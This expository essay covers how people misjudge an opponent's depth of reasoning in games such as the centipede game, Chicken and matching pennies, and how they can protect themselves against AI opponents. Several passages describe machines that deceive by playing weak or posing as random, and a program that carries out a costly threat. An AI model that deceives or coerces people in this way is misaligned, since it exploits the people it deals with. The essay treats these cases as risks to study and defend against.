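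In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2016) studied whether people take risks when they think their opponent is a weak reasoner. In his game, two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by taking enough items to make each round's total four. After two rounds, eight items are gone and the first player has to take the ninth.

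Winning as the second player paid 200 units, winning as the first player paid 500, and losing paid 50 (60 units were worth a dollar). A player who knew the trick could therefore go second for a safe 200 or go first and hope for a mistake. If p is the probability that the opponent makes one, going first is better on average when

500p + 50(1 − p) > 200, which means p > 1/3

A misjudgement in either direction is costly here too. If she takes an expert for a beginner and goes first, she gets 50 instead of 200. If she takes a beginner who would have made a mistake for an expert, she gets 200 instead of 500. (Both players stated whether they wanted to go first or second, and chance decided whose choice counted.)

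Rampal let 74 students practise the game for 12 rounds and then mixed them with 80 beginners. The experienced students had learned the winning strategy but were significantly more likely to give it up and go first when they knew their opponent was a beginner.

In another treatment, Rampal didn't tell students how experienced their opponents were. The experienced students instead watched each opponent play a similar game against a computer that never made mistakes. They were more likely to gamble against an opponent who had lost to the computer, and their guesses about an opponent's experience became more accurate as they saw more moves.

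People can estimate an opponent's depth of reasoning from its behaviour and act sensibly on the estimate, but a strong opponent might play badly on purpose to look weak. That wouldn't have been worthwhile in Rampal's experiment, since losing to the computer meant giving up a prize of 500 units, and luring an experienced student into going first would have gained the player at most 150. A machine with nothing at stake in the earlier game would have no such reason to play well. Rampal didn't test this, but it is a reason not to judge a machine by how it plays when little depends on the result.

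### The centipede game

Overrating an opponent can be costly when both sides could gain by continuing to cooperate. Economists study this with the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or pass. The total doubles with every pass, and whoever stops the game takes four fifths of it. In the version that most of the chess experiments used, the payoffs are:

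| Turn | Who decides | Ann's payoff if the game stops here | Bob's payoff if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Bob | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | Ann | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Bob | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | Ann | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Bob | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | – | $256 | $64 |

On the sixth turn, Bob gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so if he cares only about his own money, he stops. Ann can foresee this on the fifth turn, so she stops to get $64 instead of $32. Bob can foresee that on the fourth turn, so he stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so Ann stops on the first turn and takes $4. Together they earn $5, but they would have earned $320 if both had passed every time.

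Even a little doubt about Bob's reasoning can make passing the better choice for Ann. Suppose she plans to pass on the first turn and stop on the third. If Bob passes with probability q, she earns an average of 16q + 2(1 − q) dollars, which is more than the $4 she gets by stopping at once whenever q is above one in seven. Stopping at once is therefore better only if she is at least 86 percent sure that Bob will stop on his first turn.

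People usually pass in the centipede game. In an early experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, only 37 of 662 games ended on the first turn. But in *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) ran a field experiment with highly ranked chess players, who are used to working backwards and know that their opponents are too. Of these players, 69 percent stopped immediately, including every Grandmaster (the highest title in chess).

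Chess players and students then played the game ten times in a laboratory. According to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013), only 3 percent of the games between students ended on the first turn. The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* reports that this was ten times as common when students faced chess players. The students were no better at backward induction than before, so their opponents' reputation is a natural explanation. But some students may have learned to stop early during the ten games, after a chess player had stopped before them.

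Stopping early is a misjudgement only if the opponent would have passed. If Bob is certain to stop on the second turn, Ann is right to take her $4. Together they still lose nearly everything they could have earned, but Ann couldn't have prevented this alone. So the laboratory result shows that believing an opponent reasons deeply can destroy joint gains, but it doesn't show that the belief was wrong.

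Some of the Grandmasters in the field data may have overrated their opponents. causal-methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching page that uses the data, lists 211 pairs. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first stopped at once, and 22 of them had an opponent without any chess title. Among first movers who weren't Grandmasters, International Masters or Federation Masters, roughly 60 percent stopped at once. If the untitled opponents would have stopped just as often on the second turn, a Grandmaster who passed once would have earned about $7.60 on average instead of $4. This estimate is rough because nobody observed what those opponents would have done after a pass.

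### Chess players who didn't stop

A later experiment did not replicate the field result. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, recruited players at two American chess tournaments and had 102 pairs play the same game. Only 3.9 percent of the games ended on the first turn, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped there. First movers who passed earned an average of $44.85, so a player who stopped on the first turn because she expected her opponent to reason perfectly would have given up about $41.

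These players could work backwards. Levitt and colleagues also had them play a race in which two players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. When they could add from 1 to 9, the second player could always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. In 57 percent of the games, a player brought the total to 10 and then hit every later winning total. Fifteen people played perfectly in both this race and a harder version. None of the ten who moved first in the centipede game stopped on the first turn.

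Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to making deals, such as agreeing on a draw or splitting prize money in advance. One Grandmaster told them that he would have stopped against an enemy, but that "this man is my friend". Beliefs about depth also can't explain why 37 percent of the players who reached the sixth turn passed and gave up $64, since there was nothing left to predict.

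However, Levitt and colleagues repeated only the field experiment. They didn't match students with chess players, so their results don't directly contradict the tenfold increase in the laboratory. In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) objects that both groups of researchers treated chess players as people who know that everyone involved is rational, even though no experimenter can verify what players know about each other.

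Wang therefore asked players what they believed. In Pittsburgh, 120 students played a three-turn game for 15 rounds, half of them with a growing total and half with a fixed one. Players were less likely to believe that their opponents would maximise their own earnings when the total could grow. So a player may pass because she expects her opponent to care about the larger total, even if she thinks both of them could work backwards perfectly.

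Researchers disagree about how much such motives matter. In *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016) designed 16 versions of the game to separate the possible explanations. In most of them, only about 10 percent of people stopped on the first turn. Level-k reasoning explained the choices of some players who didn't follow the equilibrium. A model in which people make mistakes, but less often when the mistakes cost more, explained most of the others. Altruism and similar preferences explained very little.

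The chess experiments leave it unclear how strongly a reputation for deep reasoning affects play in this game. Rampal's experiment is better evidence that such beliefs matter, because players gain nothing by cooperating in a winner-take-all game. Stopping at once also seems to be a mistake in most games against ordinary people. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) reviewed the experiments and found that players cooperate frequently except under extreme conditions, and *Reasons for Cooperating* reports that they earn more as a result.

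A person who expects a machine to do flawless backward induction has the same reason to stop at once as a student facing a Grandmaster. But the machine may not play that way, even if it can reason that far. The largest Qwen model, for example, usually kept contributing to the common pot even in the last round. Such a partner might well have passed in the centipede game too, but a person who took her $4 at once would not have learned whether it would.

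### From misjudgement to conflict

In the centipede game, the worst outcome is a small payment. Clifton is concerned with situations in which a failure to cooperate destroys something, such as wars and threats that one side carries out. One game in the agenda is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and lose 10 each.

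The level-k model shows how misjudged depth can cause a crash. Suppose a level-0 driver chooses at random. A level-1 driver then swerves, since driving on would cost her 4.5 on average and swerving only 0.5. A level-2 driver expects the other to swerve and drives on, a level-3 driver expects the other to drive on and swerves, and the pattern alternates from there. Suppose Ann now plays against a program and chooses the best response to the level she attributes to it:

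| Program's actual level | Level Ann attributes to it | What both do | Ann's payoff | Her payoff if she had judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (too low) | Drive on | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 (too high) | Drive on | −10 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 (too high) | Swerve | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (too low) | Swerve | 0 | 1 |

Ann crashes when she wrongly expects the program to swerve, which can happen whether she underestimates or overestimates how deeply it reasons. With these payoffs, driving on is worthwhile only if she is more than 90 percent sure that the program will swerve. A player in the level-k model never doubts her estimate, which adds to the danger.

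In real disputes, there is usually a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. Clifton discusses two countries disputing a territory worth d. If the first wins a war with probability p and fighting costs each side c, the first expects pd − c from a war and the second expects (1 − p)d − c. With d = 100, p = 0.5 and c = 20, each side expects 30, so any peaceful division that gives both more than 30 is better for both than fighting.

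Suppose Ann and a machine negotiate for opposing sides over how to split 100. If they fight, each side expects 30, because the war destroys the other 40. Ann thinks the machine hasn't worked out what it could gain by fighting, so she demands 75 and leaves it 25. The machine has worked it out, so it refuses and they fight. If she had overrated the machine instead, she might have believed it knew the least she would accept and settled for 31. That would have been a poor deal for her, but it would have avoided the war.

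Overrating a machine's reasoning can lead to conflict when the machine makes a threat. Suppose a program threatens a costly trade boycott unless Ann accepts its terms. Once she has refused, the boycott would hurt the program's own side and gain it nothing, so backward induction implies that a rational player wouldn't carry it out. Ann credits the program with this reasoning, treats the threat as a bluff and refuses. But the program follows a fixed rule and starts the boycott. Its designers may have chosen the rule because they foresaw that a flexible program's threats wouldn't be believable, in which case Ann also underrated the designers' reasoning.

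Ann takes a similar risk when she bluffs. If she expects a program to take her threats at face value, but it has inferred that people in her position often bluff, it will ignore her. She then has to back down or carry out a threat she never wanted to act on.

Both sides may try to avoid this problem by committing first. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel leaves the other driver no better choice than to swerve. Clifton warns of commitment races, in which AI systems or the people overseeing them rush to commit before the other side does. The tactic works only if the other driver sees the wheel thrown out, understands what it means and can still swerve. Someone who overrates a machine may expect it to understand a commitment that it can't interpret, while someone who underrates it may not realise that it has foreseen her commitment and already made its own.

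This account of conflict is an argument from simple models. Clifton presents no experiment that links misjudged depth to conflict, but does cite evidence on the role of commitment. In a war game run by Quek, human subjects went to war much more often when they couldn't enforce their commitments.

The escalation experiment by Ferraz and Houf comes closer to measuring what beliefs about a machine cost in a conflict. People bid less when they thought they might face an optimising machine, and this saved them money because every extra point bid was a loss to the pair. The same belief could reduce a player's earnings in the centipede game, where stopping early means giving up a growing total.

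Negotiation lies between these two games, because a cautious person may avoid a fight but settle for too little. In the experiment by Vijayakumar and colleagues, people accepted unfair offers from a supposed AI. Accepting leaves a person better off than refusing when there is only one offer, but in longer negotiations it could lead the machine to offer less. The three-round bargaining experiment by Fu and colleagues is better suited to studying this trade-off, since people can refuse an offer and still reach a deal later.

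## How can people limit their losses against a machine they may have misjudged?

People can protect themselves by playing in a way that is safe whatever the machine does, by limiting how much they risk on their opinion of it, or by watching for signs that the opinion is wrong. Sometimes they can also choose rules under which it doesn't matter how deeply the machine reasons. Most of these protections work best when one side's gain is the other's loss, and people give up more by using them when both sides could gain from cooperating.

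### Playing safe

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Suppose Ann wins $1 from a program if the coins match and loses $1 if they don't. If the program can predict her, she loses $1 every round. But if she tosses her coin, she matches half the time whatever the program shows, so she breaks even on average. This holds even if the program reasons far more deeply than she does and knows that she is tossing.

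Tossing the coin is Ann's maximin strategy, meaning that its worst possible average result is better than that of any other strategy. Suppose she instead shows heads 70 percent of the time because she thinks the program favours heads. If the program always shows heads, she wins 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40 a round on average. If it has detected her habit and always shows tails, she loses $0.40 a round on average.

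*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) uses this game to measure the trade-off. A player who knew what the program would show could win $1 every round. When Ann's belief is right, she earns λ and falls short of that $1 by 1 − λ, which is her missed opportunity. When her belief is wrong, she loses λ and falls short by 1 + λ, which is her risk. The two always add up to 2, so she can reduce one only by increasing the other.

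| How often Ann shows heads | Result if she is right | Result if she is wrong | Missed opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 70% | +$0.40 | −$0.40 | $0.60 | $1.40 |
| 100% | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | $0 | $2.00 |

Ann hedges because her estimate of the odds may be wrong, or because the program may change its play in response to hers. If she fully trusted her estimate, she would have no reason to hedge, since even a 60 percent chance of heads makes showing heads every time the best choice on average.

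Hide and seek has the same structure. If Devaine and colleagues' players had tossed a coin to decide where to look, they would have broken even on average against every program. They did slightly worse than that when they thought they were playing slot machines. But by tossing a coin, they would have given up their winnings from the program that preferred one side. They would also have needed an actual coin, because people who try to choose at random tend to produce patterns.

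Safe play can give up much more when both sides could gain. In the centipede game, Ann's maximin choice is to stop at once for $4, because passing might leave her with $2. In the 11–20 game, the safe request of 20 gives up any chance of the bonus. In Chicken, swerving limits Ann's loss to 1, but a program that can predict she will always play safe will drive on every time.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

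*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit a weak opponent without giving up the protection of safe play. The paper covers repeated games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of such a game is the average result a player can guarantee herself, and in matching pennies this value is 0.

Their method relies on gifts, which are mistakes by the opponent that pay a player more than the value of the game even when she plays safe. Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts, because tossing a coin earns Ann 0 on average whatever the program does. Suppose the program can also forfeit the round and pay Ann $1. It should never do this, but if it does, Ann can stake the dollar on her theory that it favours heads by showing heads herself. If she is wrong, she loses the dollar and is back at 0, which is the most she could have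 guaranteed.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes how the algorithms keep a running count of gifts, k. In one version, the player updates it after each round:

new k = old k + (average result of her strategy against the opponent's actual choice) − (value of the game)

Ann never uses a strategy that could make her lose more than k on average, compared with the value of the game. If k is 1 and she shows heads with a probability of 70 percent, k falls by 0.40, to 0.60, when the program shows tails. She can go on testing her theory until k runs out, and then she returns to tossing the coin.

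The count uses averages because lucky wins aren't gifts. Suppose Ann tosses a coin to choose her move in ordinary matching pennies and, if she wins $1, plays heads in the next round. A program that has worked out her plan shows tails and wins the dollar back. If she loses the first round, she is down $1 and tosses again. Over two rounds, she breaks even half the time and loses an average of $1 the other half, so her average loss is 50 cents.

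Ann is guaranteed to earn at least the value of the game on average, whatever her opponent does. This holds even if a deeper opponent makes mistakes on purpose to lure her, because she never risks more than she has gained from the mistakes. The guarantee would also have protected her in the hide-and-seek game with a last round worth $20. That game has no gifts, so she would have kept tossing a coin however often the program hid behind the wall.

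Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their algorithms in Kuhn poker, a version of poker with a three-card deck. Against strong opponents that adapted, all the safe methods did better than a player who chose the best response to her current model of the opponent.

Later work tries to make such exploitation safe in more complicated settings. The agents in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) look for habits in an opponent's play and, before using an exploit, calculate how much a perfect opponent could win against it. This works only in games small enough for a computer to solve completely. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a different standard, "adaptation safety", under which trying to exploit an opponent should leave a player no more exploitable than before. This seems more realistic for people, who rarely start from a perfectly safe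 strategy.

When both sides can gain, a player may have to accept some risk to benefit. Damer and Gini developed a method for such games that accounts for how confident a player is in her prediction of the other player and how large a loss she will tolerate. In the centipede game, for example, a player who could safely take $4 on her first turn can pass instead if she is willing to risk ending up with $2. If the other player also passes, she can take $16.

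These are all methods for programs. A person could follow the rule about gifts by hand in matching pennies, but would need software to identify gifts in a more complex game.

### Noticing that the machine doesn't fit

A player who can imagine only opponents who reason less deeply than she does will mistake a deeper opponent for one of them. She may still notice that its behaviour doesn't fit any opponent she can imagine. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *ℵ-IPOMDP* and tested it on simulated agents.

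In the main game, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything that round. The receiver thinks a sender either makes random offers or bargains, which means starting low and raising the offer after each refusal until it reaches a limit. The receiver should refuse low offers from a bargaining sender to push them up, but accept every offer from a random sender, because refusing has no effect on the next one.

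A sender that reasons one level deeper can exploit this. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a bargaining sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. The receiver doesn't treat the low offers as evidence against its theory, because a random sender choosing among 11 possible offers produces any run of twelve, including twelve offers of 0.1, with the same probability of (1/11)^12. On average, the deceptive senders kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

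Alon and colleagues added two checks to the receiver. One tests the pattern of offers by running them through a file-compression program, because nearly identical offers compress more than random ones. The other tests the receiver's total earnings. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so 12 rounds should bring in about 6 units, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A sender that offers 0.5 once and 0.1 eleven times pays only 1.6.

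If the sender fails these checks for every type the receiver can imagine, the receiver stops trying to predict it and refuses all further offers. Both sides then earn nothing, but a sender that foresees this has a reason to offer more.

The checks restrained the deceptive senders. With one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. The senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and pay more to avoid detection. A sender that always kept at least half of each unit stayed in the game only when the checks were lenient.

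But a more equal split doesn't always leave the receiver better off, and no setting of the checks was best against every sender. Against the less demanding deceptive sender, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no checks. Strict settings also caused false alarms against senders that were random. If the receiver wrongly refuses everything with five rounds left, it gives up an average of 2.5 units.

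### When a false alarm is cheap

False alarms do less harm when the player can fall back on a maximin strategy. In Alon and colleagues' other game, one player chooses a row and the other a column in each of 12 rounds. The game has two possible sets of payoffs. The row player may know which set applies, but the column player does not, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. Suppose Ann is the row player and knows that the table below applies. It shows what she wins from the column player.

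| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

The other set swaps the left and middle columns and also swaps the two rows. A straightforward row player chooses top under the payoffs above and bottom under the other set, so her choices reveal which set applies.

Ann can bluff by choosing bottom. A column player who believes her picks left, expecting to lose nothing, and Ann wins 4. But a column player who reasons more deeply recognises the bluff and picks right, and Ann loses 2 a round. If she doesn't check whether the column player behaves like anyone she can imagine, she attributes the strange choices to chance and keeps losing. The check shows her that the column player doesn't, so she switches to top, her maximin choice. The column player's best reply is then middle, which gives both players 0.

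People could use a rough version of this check. In 60 rounds of hide and seek against a hider that can't predict her, Ann should guess right about 30 times, and she will guess right 22 times or fewer only about 3 percent of the time. If she does that badly, she can start choosing by coin toss. If it was a false alarm, she loses at most the chance to exploit a weak opponent. But this check misses small losses. In the casino version, Devaine and colleagues' players fell short of 30 by less than one guess on average, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck in a single session.

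A failed check doesn't prove that the machine reasons more deeply. Alon and colleagues warn that the player may have misjudged how ordinary opponents behave, and that an oversensitive check can produce something like paranoia. Unexpected generosity from a sender also triggers their earnings check. Language models can behave strangely for reasons unrelated to depth, so a surprise isn't necessarily manipulation. If the two sides can communicate, a warning may be enough, and it costs much less than refusing every further offer.

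### Rules that make depth irrelevant

Sometimes people can avoid the problem by choosing the rules of the game. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Ann and she is bidding against several programs:

| Highest rival bid | Ann's result if she bids $70 | If she bids $100 | If she bids $130 |
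|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | +$40 | +$40 | +$40 |
| $80 | $0 | +$20 | +$20 |
| $120 | $0 | $0 | −$20 |

Bidding $100 is a dominant strategy, meaning it is never worse than the alternatives, so Ann doesn't have to think about how the programs reason. In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, she would have to guess their bids to decide how far below $100 to bid.

A dominant strategy protects only people who recognise it, and most of Barak and Costa-Gomes's students missed the one in the two-player beauty contest. In 1987, Kagel, Harstad and Levin found that people in second-price auctions often bid more than the item was worth to them. People did much better in ascending auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, although the best strategy is essentially the same.

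*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) defines a strategy as obviously dominant if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. For example, Ann is bidding in an ascending auction for an item worth $100 to her, and she plans to stay in until the price reaches that amount. If she leaves at $60, she gains nothing. If she keeps to her plan, the worst result is also that she gains nothing, so she can see that staying is right without considering what anyone else will do.

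The sealed-bid version fails this test. Bidding $100 may earn Ann nothing, while bidding $130 could earn her nearly $100 if the other bids are very low. To see that $130 is still no better, she has to compare the two bids case by case, as in the table. In Li's experiments, people chose the dominant strategy significantly more often when it was obviously dominant.

When designers can't find a rule with a dominant strategy, they may still find one that suits people who reason a limited number of steps. Suppose honesty is a player's best reply as long as the others are honest. If level-0 players are honest, level-1 players should be honest too, then level-2 players, and so on, so it doesn't matter how deeply anyone reasons. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, found that rules for level-k players have to meet almost the same conditions as rules for players in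 equilibrium. But this approach depends on what people think level-0 players do. If Ann believes a machine lies by default, honesty may no longer be her best reply.

### Where such rules aren't available

Even a second-price auction protects Ann only if somebody runs it honestly. If the seller's program can see her bid of $100, it can add a fake bid of $99 and take nearly all her gain. She also has to know what the item is worth to her. If she were bidding for a used car and the other bidders knew its condition, she would tend to win when the car was bad, so she would have to work out what their bids implied about the car.

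Bargaining is harder still. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary rule can both make honesty the best strategy for both sides and produce every worthwhile deal without outside money.

A fixed price is simple, but it rules out some deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a neutral party sets a price of $50, and Ann and the seller's program can each only accept or refuse. Ann should accept whenever the item is worth more than $50 to her, however sophisticated the program is. But if the item is worth $45 to her and $30 to the seller, they miss a deal that would have created $15 of value.

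In open-ended bargaining, nobody fixes the price, the number of offers or the kinds of threat each side can make. Ann's best offer depends on what the machine will do next, so she has to predict it.

The two sides can sometimes agree to simplify the game. Clifton describes a proposal by Powell that countries disputing a territory they can't divide use a simulator they both trust to determine who would have won a war. If Ann and a machine settled their dispute over 100 this way, each would expect 50 instead of the 30 they would expect from a war. They would still have to agree on the odds and accept the result, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

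*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) discusses a more gradual approach modelled on disarmament. The players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before taking the next step. If the machine gives up its most harmful options first, Ann has less to lose from misjudging it. But the steps must be ordered so that neither side ever has a reason to stop halfway, and for some games no such order exists.

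### Would it help to tell people how a machine reasons?

If Ann has misjudged a machine, its developer could tell her how it reasons. No experiment described so far was designed to test this as a safeguard, but several provide relevant evidence.

Describing a machine seems to help people most when the description covers what it will do, as it did for Akiyama and colleagues' trading computers. People told only that a machine is rational still have to work that out. In Johnson and colleagues' bargaining game, teaching people backward induction lowered their offers by more than switching their opponents from people to rational computers had.

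So teaching people about the game may be more useful than telling them about the machine. Clifton suggests exploring practical advice for people who oversee AI systems, including how to bargain in a crisis. The bargaining lesson is some evidence that such advice could work, at least in simple games.

Vague labels seem to help least. In Ferraz and Houf's bidding experiment, the word "AI" alone had no detectable effect, but mentioning that the machine was trained to play optimally did. Telling people that a machine adapts to them may also be enough to make them think strategically about it. Griessinger and colleagues' students knew that their programs adapted and thought strategically about them, while Devaine and colleagues' slot-machine players didn't know and mostly failed to. But the two experiments used different games and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

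Disclosure also has drawbacks. People often cooperate less once they know their partner is a machine, and a program that announces each move in advance loses every round of matching pennies. A developer whose machine competes with its users therefore has a reason to be vague or to mislead them, so users need some way to check what the developer tells them.

Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss programs that can read each other's code, which is the most complete form of disclosure. Suppose two people each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each person earns 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one program defects, its owner earns 4 and the other person earns 0. One design cooperates outright 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice.

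When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each layer has a 1 percent chance of ending the chain, so it averages about 100 layers, and both programs cooperate. If Ann submitted a program that always defects, she would earn 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 on average, rather than 3. She can work this out from the code, without estimating how deeply the other program reasons.

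This would be much harder with a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a simple rule. The machine can't read Ann's mind either, so she would have to let a program play for her. Clifton's open problems include how to verify a system's inner workings in practice, and how agents of unequal ability should deal with each other when their workings are visible.

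Clifton points out that greater transparency could also make some conflicts worse, because it makes dangerous commitments more effective. If Ann can verify that a machine will carry out its threats, she is less likely to mistake a real threat for a bluff, but its designers also gain more from building a machine that makes threats.
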